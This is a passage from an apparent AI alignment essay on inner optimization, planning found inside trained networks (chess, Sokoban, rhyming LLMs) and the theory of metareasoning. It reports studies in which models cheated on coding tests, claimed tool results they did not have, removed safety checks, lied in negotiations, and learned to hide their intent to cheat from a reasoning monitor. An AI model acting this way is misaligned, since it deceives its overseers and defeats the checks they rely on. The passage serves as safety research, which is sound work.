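Strong inner optimization requires more than an unpleasant character. Marks and colleagues describe an agent roughly as something that prefers some futures to others, predicts the results of its actions, and acts to get the outcomes it prefers. The standard tests of emergent misalignment hardly measure this. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes something illegal or unethical, but not if it only expresses a wish for more power. A model can meet this definition by suggesting a bank robbery in one line. Carrying out the robbery would take far more planning, and a comically evil character might be bad at it.

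The experiments on cheating come closer to goal pursuit. Reinforcement learning taught a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family to cheat on programming tests about 80 per cent of the time. The model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it became more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that blocked its objective. Even these results show only that the model became more willing to do such things, not that it became better at planning them.

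A new character can still improve a model's performance if the model had an ability it wasn't using. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that can write good code but often writes mediocre code, because mediocre code is common in its training text. Further training can draw out the better code without teaching the model much that is new. But the character can't exceed what the underlying network can compute. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether an assistant's agency belongs entirely to the character or partly to the network that simulates it.

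A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent such gains. Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to reason before answering school mathematics questions. Its accuracy rose from 66 to 91 per cent without the penalty and to 88 per cent with it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the same kind of penalty stopped another model from learning arithmetic with the meanings of the operator symbols swapped. The original model almost always got this task wrong. So improving an ability may require little KL divergence if the original model already has much of it. However, the mathematics experiment didn't involve a change of character.

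A test of the stronger claim would have to measure character, goal pursuit and KL divergence in the same long task. A simulated business like the one Marks and colleagues mention would suit. In theirs, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model told to maximize profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Researchers could run the original model and a fine-tuned copy in the same simulation and compare their profits. They could also block the most obvious profitable strategy partway through, to see whether the model finds another. As controls, they could fine-tune a second copy on harmless advice and instruct the original model to act as a shrewd, ruthless trader. If the instructed model did as well as the first fine-tuned copy, the fine-tuning had probably only drawn out an ability the model already had.

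To measure the KL divergence, the researchers would record everything the fine-tuned model writes in each run and compute the probability of those words under both models. The difference between the two log probabilities, averaged over runs, is the divergence for a whole run, and plotting it message by message would show where the divergence builds up. Suppose the original model reaches a profit target in 5 per cent of runs and the fine-tuned one in 60 per cent. That change in success rate requires a divergence of at least 1.1 nats. If the measured divergence were 5 nats, nearly all of it in the first few messages, the result would support the switching argument. If it were 200 nats and growing steadily at the end, a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats would have ruled this behaviour out. If the messages became crueller but profits stayed the same, the model would have changed character without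 optimizing any harder.

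## Planning inside trained neural networks

The remedies considered so far mostly assume that someone designed the agent's search and can change it. Designers can limit a planner's density ratio, for example, or make it stop at the first adequate plan. But nobody writes the search in a trained neural network. Training adjusts millions of parameters until the network's outputs score well, and if this produces a planning procedure, the designers must find it before they can make it milder.

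Researchers looking for planning inside a network must also decide what would count as finding it, because they use the word "planning" for several things. A network may represent future steps, so that its internal activity contains information about what it will do later, much as a pianist playing from memory knows the next ten bars without having compared them with any others. It may also represent alternative courses of action and compare them, and it may choose between them by estimating how good each one is. Only this choice by estimated value is inner optimization, which means selecting for a high score before acting.

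### Why training might produce a search

The best-known argument that training can produce inner search is in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a trained model that does its own optimizing a mesa-optimizer. Performing well takes a certain number of bits of selection. Training can supply them in advance by tuning the model's habits, or the model can supply them by searching for a good action when a situation arises.

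Suppose a model will face *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training supplies *P* bits of selection in total. Training spends *f*(*x*) of these on finding an algorithm that can supply *x* bits by itself whenever it runs, and it divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits. For example, let *P* be 10,000, and let a search that supplies 20 bits cost 2,000 to find. With ten situations, habits alone provide 1,000 bits for each, and adding the search lowers this to 820. With 1,000 situations, habits alone provide only 10 bits for each, and adding the search raises this to 28. So the more varied the environment, the more useful a search becomes. Hubinger and his co-authors compare this to evolution, which gave plants fairly simple fixed policies but gave animals nervous systems that can work out what to do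 in a new situation.

They describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is probably that the situations have nothing in common. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but a habit such as not leaving the queen undefended helps in many of them. The number of situations that need separate treatment may therefore be much smaller than it looks.

Their other main argument is that training tends to favour simple models, and a search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A general method for solving mazes takes fewer bits to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it might find the general method even if it uses only one maze.

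Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that models may learn to optimize by learning to predict people, since people often optimize and a model could reuse the same mechanisms for its own decisions. But training might never reach a mesa-optimizer, even if one would perform well, because methods such as gradient descent improve a model through small changes, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance at all.

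### Whether a search is worth the computation

A forum post called *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the compression argument. If computing time doesn't matter, the shortest program for a task will usually be some kind of search. The post's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Bogosort is easy to describe, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items, whereas a sensible method needs a few dozen comparisons.

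Modern training fixes the amount of computation and searches for the parameters that do best within it, rather than for the shortest program. The post uses a hypothetical budget of 100 kilobytes of memory and 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. Under such a budget, computation the network uses to evaluate bad candidates is unavailable for running better heuristics. The author therefore expects gradient descent to favour something closer to a large bundle of heuristics.

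This is a good reason to doubt that a network will contain a long search, but a short search can still be intense. Suppose that evaluating a batch of plans takes five of the 50 steps. The network then has time for at most ten rounds, too few for the earlier hill climber, which needed about 39 sequential evaluations. But if each round examined many plans in parallel and kept the equivalent of the best tenth, ten rounds would amount to 33 bits of selection.

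The post includes several exceptions to its argument. The argument doesn't apply to control in Demski's sense. Training may still produce search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Future training methods might also favour short descriptions more strongly, as evolution does because the plan for a brain must fit in a genome.

Much of the discussion below the post was about what "search" means. The author meant what Demski calls selection. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, meant any general method that finds good solutions to a broad class of problems. He pointed out that human problem solvers spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, and little on evaluating complete solutions. The author replied that this wasn't very search-like, and gave the example of Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations directly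 without trying candidates.

Neither definition is quite what we need for mildness. A procedure that computes the best plan directly is just as likely to output it as one that finds it by evaluating a million candidates, so the density ratio is the same. Even if the post is right about how networks work, that would not make their outputs mild, because most of the selection would have taken place during training.

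### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, combines a network with an external search that tries out moves. The network is trained to match the results of that search, so it could have learned to search internally or merely to reproduce the answers, and it is hard to tell which.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network on its own, choosing each move in a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. They counted each side's turn as a move, so the third move in a puzzle is the player's second.

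Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of the same position, then copied the internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original one. If the network's answer changed a lot, it depended on information held at that square. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most important of the unrelated squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

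The researchers also found a component that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the third move from the network's internal activity, and it was right 92 per cent of the time.

This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. It doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play, because the researchers chose positions where simple rules would fail. It also concerns only the best line of play, so it can't show whether the network compared that line with others.

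Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network for look-ahead over more moves and found weak traces of the seventh move, the player's fourth. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good continuations, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disrupting the third move of one continuation often made the network more likely to begin the other, as would be expected if it compares the two lines. However, Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or only matching sophisticated patterns, and the experiment doesn't show that it assigns a value to each line.

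A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that the network selects moves by their value, at least in some positions. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the network ended up playing a different move, usually a quieter one. They repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 of these puzzles and got results similar to those for solved puzzles, so look-ahead was still working.

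Leela's network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. When the researchers applied it to the positions after each move, the estimate was higher for the correct move than for the one the network played in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This suggests that the network's final choice in these puzzles depends more on a tendency towards safe play than on estimated value. However, the network might use some other internal measure of value, and these puzzles are by definition positions where it went wrong.

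### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers have studied one Sokoban-playing network in more detail than any other planning network. It uses a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019, with three layers that run three times before each move. It learned the game from rewards alone, without an explicit model of the game to plan with.

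In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on the network's activity to predict which way the network would push each box. The probe correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. When the researchers edited the activity so that the probe predicted a different direction, the box went in that direction about 49 per cent of the time. Edits that would obviously have trapped a box tended to fail. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked.

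They also confirmed that the network performs better when it has extra time to compute. Showing it the same picture six times before it could move raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. On levels that it solved only with this extra time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it had to move immediately.

Even without extra thinking steps, the network sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level, though it lost 0.1 points for every step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and forcing it to take six thinking steps eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles. So the network had learned to delay until its plan was better.

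A plan might improve with time because the network is searching among several plans or because it is revising a single one. The researchers looked for an internal estimate of each plan's value and didn't find one. The levels where thinking helped were also not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine many positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

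Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reached a more positive conclusion from a similar network. They required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To test whether it acted on them, they built levels with a short and a long route and altered the network's activity so that it represented the long one. With 200 levels of each type, they got the following success rates, depending on which layer they altered:

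| Altered plan | Network takes the long route | Same test with random alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Where the player walks | 90 to 99% | 28 to 34% |
| Where the player pushes a box | 56 to 81% | 4 to 32% |

The evidence that the network *evaluates* plans is much weaker. In several examples, it first represented a direct route to a target and then replaced it with a longer one that avoided an obstacle. It may have rated the direct route as worse, but a rule that erases any route blocked by an obstacle would have the same effect.

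### How the Sokoban network chooses a route

Later work on the same kind of network found such a rule. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies internal grids of numbers, or channels, that directly represent the plan. Each channel mostly stands for one direction, and a high number on a square means that the network plans to push a box in that direction when it gets there. Wiping the memory of the 59 channels that store routes lowered the success rate by 58 per cent, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

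The network builds a route from both ends. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target, then extends these marks one square at a time until they meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Making the negative numbers positive prevented this erasure in 85 per cent of cases in the channels for distant steps, and in 49 per cent in those for the next few steps.

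If two routes from a box are still available, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active, so the suppression reflects a real comparison of alternatives.

The network may also be selecting pushes by value. The researchers argue that the numbers work much like estimates of how good each push would be, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the push with the highest number. They conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist and that this network is an example.

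But the numbers are a poor measure of value. The training reward falls with every extra step, yet the numbers don't reflect the length of a route. In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one.

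In normal play, the network usually finds short routes because they connect first. Once one route connects, the network suppresses the others, which is close to Simon's original rule for satisficing. The network therefore seems to optimize internally, but only mildly. Choosing between two equally promising routes takes only one bit of selection, and most of the computation goes into constructing a possible route.

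Knowing the mechanism also lets people adjust it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a level on a 40-by-40 grid when the researchers multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes. A factor below 1 should make it harder for the network to maintain long routes, which would be a crude way of limiting its search. Doing the same to a large language model would require first finding an equivalent set of weights, which may not exist.

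### Planned rhymes

Some evidence suggests that language models plan too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of a first line about a man grabbing a carrot, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

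So the model represented a word several words before writing it, and this affected the words in between. It also had more than one candidate available. But the experiment doesn't show that the model estimated how good each line would be and chose the better one. "Rabbit" may simply have been the stronger association. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt studied, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every level.

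The studies support the three claims to different degrees:

| Study | Represents future steps | Compares alternatives | Selects by estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cruz, chess | Yes | Some evidence | Not shown |
| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | Yes | Not the main question | Evidence against, in puzzles it gets wrong |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), Sokoban | Yes | Limited evidence | Looked for and not found |
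| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes | Suggestive examples | Suggestive examples |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a crude score |
| Lindsey and colleagues, rhymes | Yes | Two candidates present | Not shown |

### Search in written reasoning

Current language models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a second place to search. The compute-budget objection applies much less here because it concerns a single pass through the network. With a budget of 50 sequential steps per pass, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has up to 500,000 steps. It can also write down intermediate results and return to them. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to make mesa-optimization more likely, since an algorithm that can save its work doesn't have to finish within one pass.

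Sandmann and colleagues describe a reasoning language model as guiding a search over possible chains of thought. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then trains the model on the chains that succeeded. Leela's network similarly learns from the results of a search. Bush and colleagues compare how their Sokoban agent revises its plans to how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself in writing.

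Search that a model writes out is easier to recognize than search inside a network. If a model lists three ways of fixing a program, estimates each one's chance of passing the tests and picks the one most likely to pass, the text contains future steps, alternatives and a choice by value. But the model may have chosen its answer before writing the comparison. One could test this as with the Sokoban network, by editing the estimates partway through and seeing whether the choice changes to match.

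A short chain of reasoning can also be the product of intense selection. Suppose that in each round of training, developers sample many chains and reinforce the top tenth, so that the model learns to write only chains of that kind. Over several rounds this adds up to strong selection, as in the cross-entropy method. The model might then write one direct argument without mentioning any alternatives. Someone who counted the options in the text would correctly conclude that the model had hardly searched while writing that answer, but would overlook the selection during training that made the answer likely.

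### Whether penalties reduce search or hide its results

Designers might try to make a network milder by penalizing extreme outputs during training. The penalty depends only on the network's outputs, so training can reduce it in several ways. Training might weaken the inner search, change the score the search uses, or leave both unchanged and make a later part of the network reject extreme results. Nobody seems to have tested directly which of these happens.

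The last outcome occurs in the forgotten chess puzzles, where look-ahead finds the winning move but the final layers override it. Sandmann and colleagues added a fixed vector to the network's activity that reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move, and the network then solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. They cite similar findings in language models, where the middle layers contain a correct answer but late layers replace it after the model has been given false examples, or when the correct answer would contradict the user.

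The researchers think Leela overrode the correct move in the forgotten puzzles because it was applying a preference for safety that works well in ordinary positions. No penalty caused the override. They calculated what the training target would have been in those puzzles, and it put 93 per cent of its weight on the correct move. If a penalty on extreme outputs did lead to the same arrangement, the network would search hard but choose mildly, and its mildness would depend entirely on the last few layers.

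Such a filter might be easy to defeat. A single vector reversed most of Leela's overrides, and an outer search can also undo them. Given enough time, the full chess engine recovered the winning moves in the forgotten puzzles, although the network's final layer slowed it down. A language model that rejected extreme plans in a single pass might similarly return to them under best-of-*n* sampling with a large *n*.

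The compute-budget argument gives some reason to be more optimistic. A search whose results the network never uses wastes computation, so further training should tend to replace it with something useful. Leela's look-ahead remains because it helps in many other positions. A penalty on one output in a thousand would probably leave the search intact, since the other 999 would still benefit from it. Training would be more likely to dismantle the search if the penalty applied to most of what it found.

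Penalizing the reasoning itself may also change its form without changing its amount. The Sokoban network walked in circles to gain time, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained versions that could also stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These networks stood still more often and walked in circles less, but the total number of steps they spent on the two stayed about the same.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found a more worrying version of this in written reasoning. They had a second model monitor a model's reasoning on programming tasks, and penalized the model when the monitor detected an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and kept cheating. The experiment penalized signs of intent to cheat, not extreme outputs, but it shows that training can remove the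 visible signs of a strategy without removing the strategy.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest penalizing a model's running time, which they expect to make inner search less likely. The model would then rely more on heuristics learned in training. This might well reduce the search inside the network, but it would move the optimization into training without necessarily reducing it. If the training score were flawed, the heuristics could be just as extreme as the plans a search would have found.

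The Sokoban network would suit a direct test because researchers can already read its plans. They could retrain it with a penalty for solving levels in unusually few moves. The network might respond by planning less. The route channels would then predict fewer steps ahead, and extra thinking time would no longer help. Or it might plan as before and walk in circles before the last push. Its solutions would look equally slow in both cases, but in the second case the channels would contain the complete route from early in the level.

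## The value of a computation: choosing what to think about

When the Sokoban network walks in circles at the start of a level, it gives up points for thinking time. Metareasoning, or reasoning about which computation to do next and when to stop, covers such trade-offs. Simon's satisficer stops at a threshold, but in the main mathematical theory the agent *maximizes* over its computations, which is awkward if designers want a mild agent.

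### From type II rationality to a formula

In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine according to how much examining each one was likely to improve its choice of move. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), quote his later definition of "type II rationality" as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I is perfect rationality, which assumes that thinking takes no time or other resources.

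Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into working programs. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision in the same sense as an action in the world, and their *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) became the standard reference for the theory. Let *b* be the agent's present beliefs, *c* a computation and *b*′ the beliefs it will have afterwards. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the value of the computation in a form equivalent to

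VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max_a E[*U*(*a*) | *b*′]] − max_a E[*U*(*a*) | *b*] − cost(*c*)

The first term is how good the agent expects its best option to look after the computation, and the second is how good its best option looks now. The agent runs the computation with the highest value, repeats this until no computation has a positive value, and then takes the action that looks best.

A computation can be worth something only if it might change the decision. In a follow-up republished in 2013, *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, Russell gives the benefit of re-examining a move that is not currently the favourite as

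∫ (*x* − α) *p*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* above α

where α is the estimated value of the favourite and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the other move's new estimate. Estimates below α add nothing, because the agent would stay with its favourite anyway. Russell's program for the board game Othello used this rule and beat a standard search to depth six by six games to two. It examined about 76,000 positions and its opponent 4.6 million. Eight games are not many, but the saving in computation is enormous.

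### A worked example

Suppose option A is worth 0.6, and option B is worth either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. A computation costing 0.05 reveals which.

A maximizer that doesn't compute takes A, since B is worth only 0.5 on average. If it computes, it takes B half the time and A the other half, for an average of (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. The computation improves the decision by 0.15, and its value is 0.10 after subtracting 0.05 for the computing itself. If A were worth 0.95, the benefit would be zero, because neither answer could change the choice.

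A satisficer with a threshold of 0.55 already has an acceptable option in A, so it gains nothing by computing and stops. With a threshold of 0.7, neither option would be acceptable yet, and the satisficer would have to compute too.

If the computation reduced utility by 0.20, the maximizer and the first satisficer would both take A without computing. The maximizer would do so only because this loss exceeds the computation's expected benefit, so it would compute if the loss were small enough, while the satisficer still would not.

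The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a puzzle about treating calculation as an option. The agent could do better by taking the action the calculation would select without calculating first. If B is in fact worth 0.9, taking it at once yields 0.9, while computing first yields 0.85. But the agent can't simply take the better option before it knows which one that is. The formula therefore assumes that the agent is uncertain about the results of its own calculations and treats them as evidence.

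### Looking one step ahead

The formula above is also short-sighted, because it values a computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the fuller definition, which is the improvement from doing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. This value is much harder to calculate. Russell and Wefald used the simpler version, which they called the single-step assumption and others call the myopic approximation.

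The approximation fails when an agent needs two answers before either is useful. Suppose B is worth 0.9 if the paint and primer match and 0.1 if they don't. Each is equally likely to be oil-based or water-based, and checking either one subtracts 0.02 from the total value. After one check, B is still worth 0.5 on average, so the first check has a myopic value of −0.02 and the agent stops. Yet making both checks would improve the decision by 0.15, a net gain of 0.11 after subtracting 0.04 for the checks.

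Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general, although their Othello program did well with it. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) made a similar assumption for an agent that can pause to improve its plan, and the paper's algorithms also performed well in experiments.

### Deliberation as a decision process

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, put the theory on a firmer footing by treating deliberation itself as a Markov decision process, the kind of model Kosoy used for quantilizers. A state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. In each state the agent can either carry out another computation, which earns −*c*, or stop, which earns the expected utility of the option that now looks best. The value of a way of deliberating is then

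E[(expected utility of the best-looking option at the end) − *c* × (number of computations)]

In the example with A and B, stopping at the start earns 0.60. Computing subtracts 0.05 from the reward and leads to a state worth 0.9 or one worth 0.6, so the best policy has a value of 0.70.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic policy carries out a computation, the optimal policy does too. So the myopic policy can stop too early but never too late. They also proved that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. Perfect information about A and B is worth 0.15, so when *c* is 0.05, the optimal policy carries out at most three computations on average.

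This limit applies only to the average. In one of the paper's examples, the agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the agent keeps simulating the second option as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. This can continue for any number of steps, though longer runs are less likely.

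*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows that finding the best policy is NP-hard even in fairly simple versions of the problem, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Practical agents therefore use approximations, which someone has to choose.

### The maximizer inside a mild agent

Russell and Subramanian describe a system with metalevel rationality as one that "optimizes over the object-level computations to be performed" before choosing an action. An agent that combines standard metareasoning with a mild rule for the final choice therefore still maximizes when it chooses which questions to think about.

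The formula also takes a maximum over actions, which assumes that the agent will choose the best-looking one, but a mild agent may not. Suppose the agent picks at random among options that score above 0.55. If it computes and finds that B is worth 0.9, it will still take A half the time. Computing therefore raises its average result from 0.60 to only 0.675. After subtracting the penalty for computing, the gain is 0.025, a quarter of what the standard formula gives. If the penalty were 0.10, the standard formula would still give the computation a positive value, but computing would leave this agent 0.025 worse off.

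Designers could correct this by replacing the maximum with the agent's real choice rule, but that would give the metareasoner an incentive to add options that make the random choice matter less. Suppose the agent has found that B is worth 0.9 and can write variants of B, also worth 0.9, each of which subtracts 0.001 from the final result. Each variant makes the agent less likely to pick A. A metareasoner that maximizes the average result will write 15 variants, stopping when another would add less than it subtracts. The agent then takes A only one time in 17. It still chooses as randomly as before, but the choice makes little difference because almost all the options are now B or variants of it. The metareasoner could not do this with a quantilizer whose base distribution comes from outside the agent.

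The metareasoner might also favour questions whose answers raise the agent's estimate of its score. An agent with accurate beliefs can't expect a computation to raise its estimate of any particular plan. In the example, the agent's estimate of B averages 0.5 both before and after the computation, and the agent benefits only by choosing better. The problem arises when the agent is wrong about how informative its computations are.

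Suppose there are many plans like B, each really worth 0.5, and the computation returns 0.9 or 0.1 at random. An agent that trusts these results will expect a net gain of 0.10 from every check and continue until it gets a favourable one, which takes two checks on average. It then acts on a plan that it rates at 0.9 but ends up with an average of 0.40, which is 0.5 minus 0.10 for the checks, when it could have had 0.6 from A. This is the optimizer's curse applied to questions, since a maximizing metareasoner tends to choose the questions whose value it most overestimates. The satisficer with a threshold of 0.55 would have taken A at once.

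Even with accurate beliefs, a metareasoner may investigate the more variable option first. In another example from Hay and colleagues, one option is worth 1.5 or −1.5 with equal chance, and a second is worth 1.75 or 0.25, also with equal chance. Finding out either value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. The second option is better by 1 on average, yet starting with the first has a net value of 0.05 and starting with the second only about 0.01. Learning that the second is worth 1.75 would only confirm the agent's present choice. If the agent also has a safe option worth exactly 1, starting with the second becomes better, with a net value of about 0.20, compared with 0.14 for the first. So a decent safe option can lead the agent to investigate the less variable option first, even though the safe option carries no information about the other two.

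Hay and colleagues point out that the resources a simulation uses usually don't depend on the utility of the action simulated. An agent can examine a disastrous plan as easily as a safe one. This is harmless if the agent doesn't carry out the plan, and it may even help the agent spot disasters. It matters for mildness because the need to save resources doesn't keep extreme plans off the agent's shortlist.

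An agent may never ask whether an option is harmful. If option B's fumes would make the neighbours ill but the agent's score leaves this out, finding out about the fumes can't change which option scores best. The value of finding out is therefore zero minus the time and compute it takes. A satisficer would have no reason to ask either, but it might stop before it found B.

### What a cost on thinking prevents

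A price on computation can make the maximizing part stop early. Take the hill climber from before, which succeeds in half its attempts to improve a plan and halves the distance to the maximum of 1 each time. If the distance is *d*, one more attempt gains *d*/4 on average, so a metareasoner continues only while *d*/4 is greater than the cost:

| Cost per plan evaluated | Quality at which the agent stops | Plans evaluated, on average | Largest density ratio |
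|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 0.95 | 8 | 63 |
| 0.001 | 0.996 | 15 | 511 |
| 0.00000025 | 0.999999 | 39 | about 2,000,000 |

At the highest penalty for thinking, the maximizing metareasoner behaves exactly like the satisficer with a threshold of 0.95. But its threshold results from the penalty, so if a faster computer makes the penalty 50,000 times smaller, the same agent will do about five times as much work and apply more than 30,000 times as much pressure.

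How long an agent keeps computing depends as much on what it could still gain as on the penalty for each computation. If its score can't exceed 1, and its plan for painting the car already scores 0.999, perfect information is worth at most 0.001. With a penalty of 0.0001 per computation, the agent will carry out at most ten more on average, so it has little opportunity to come up with spare cameras and extra coats of paint. If the score instead counts pink cars, and the agent thinks a billion might be possible, the same bound allows ten trillion computations. A penalty on computation therefore works best together with a cap on the score.

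The agent's objective must also include a penalty for computation. An agent whose objective depends only on whether the car is pink has no reason to save electricity, so its designers would have to explicitly subtract a penalty for the computation it uses, including any it gets other systems to do.

Even then, the penalty on computation limits how much the agent thinks but has little influence on what it thinks about. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a set of notes on Russell and Wefald's book, records their simplifying assumption that the penalty for a computation depends only on how long it takes. Ten seconds spent comparing brands of paint then carries the same penalty as ten seconds spent working out how to stop the owner repainting the car, and the agent chooses whichever it expects to raise its score more. If it considers the harmful question first, stopping early offers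 no protection. A high penalty can also do harm by discouraging the agent from checking a plan that it should reject.

Some computations also have effects that no penalty for time spent would account for. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies metareasoning to an AI agent that operates software through its graphical interface. The agent may have to act in the interface to get an observation, and a single tool call may both return information and carry out an action.

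Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) suggests using the agent's utility function to constrain the part of the world that makes up its own thinking. The hope is that the resulting mildness would also protect the constraint, because an agent that optimizes less is less likely to find a way around it. Kinniment is very uncertain whether this is feasible. It seems most promising against loopholes that take a long search to find. It seems less promising against handing the thinking to another computer, which an agent penalized for its own thinking would have good reason to consider early.

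### How long language models think

Reasoning language models face the same choice when they decide how many tokens to write before answering. De Sabbata and colleagues trained models to make this choice with a reward based on the value of computation. For a question *x*, a correct answer *y* and a chain of reasoning *z*, the reward is

log π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*) − γ × (length of *z* in tokens)

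where π is the model's own probability. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer. By this formula, with γ at 0.1 as in the experiments, ten extra tokens must make that answer about 2.7 times as likely to pay for themselves.

The researchers sampled four chains for each question, kept those with above-average rewards, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. The training questions covered school science, common sense, school mathematics and logic. For comparison, they used STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on chains that lead to correct answers, whatever their length:

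| Model | Accuracy, STaR | Accuracy, De Sabbata and colleagues | Tokens, STaR | Tokens, De Sabbata and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4% | 50.1% | 223 | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 63.5% | 215 | 146 |

The gains in accuracy are within the margins of error, but the models clearly used fewer tokens. They also learned to vary how much they wrote. The smaller one wrote up to half as much on questions that it could answer without any reasoning.

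Training selects for valuable reasoning in these models, which don't calculate the value of each step as they write. This selection was fairly safe here because the reward depended on known correct answers. If a learned reward model replaced those answers, training could favour whatever reasoning the reward model scores too highly. De Sabbata and colleagues note that standard reward models push language models towards longer chains of reasoning, and that developers have had to correct for this.

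Much of the work since then has tried to match the length of reasoning to the difficulty of the question. *PACE* (2026) describes two such methods. AdaptThink trains a model to switch between thinking and answering directly, and DAST gives each question a token budget based on its difficulty. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models often think too much about simple tasks and too little about complex ones. It uses the length of a model's output as a sign of difficulty. *SmartThinker* (2026) estimates the best length for a chain of reasoning and rewards the model accordingly. It reports relative accuracy gains of up to 16.6 per cent on a competition mathematics test.

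But harder questions don't always benefit more from thinking. If a model always solves a question, or never does, more reasoning won't change the result. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of reasoning affects accuracy mainly on questions the model solves some of the time, as the formula would predict. Its training method compares sampled answers to each question to see whether longer or shorter reasoning helps. This improved accuracy by up to 4 per cent and cut the length of reasoning by 37 per cent. The paper also found that explicit rewards for length can have unintended effects on training.

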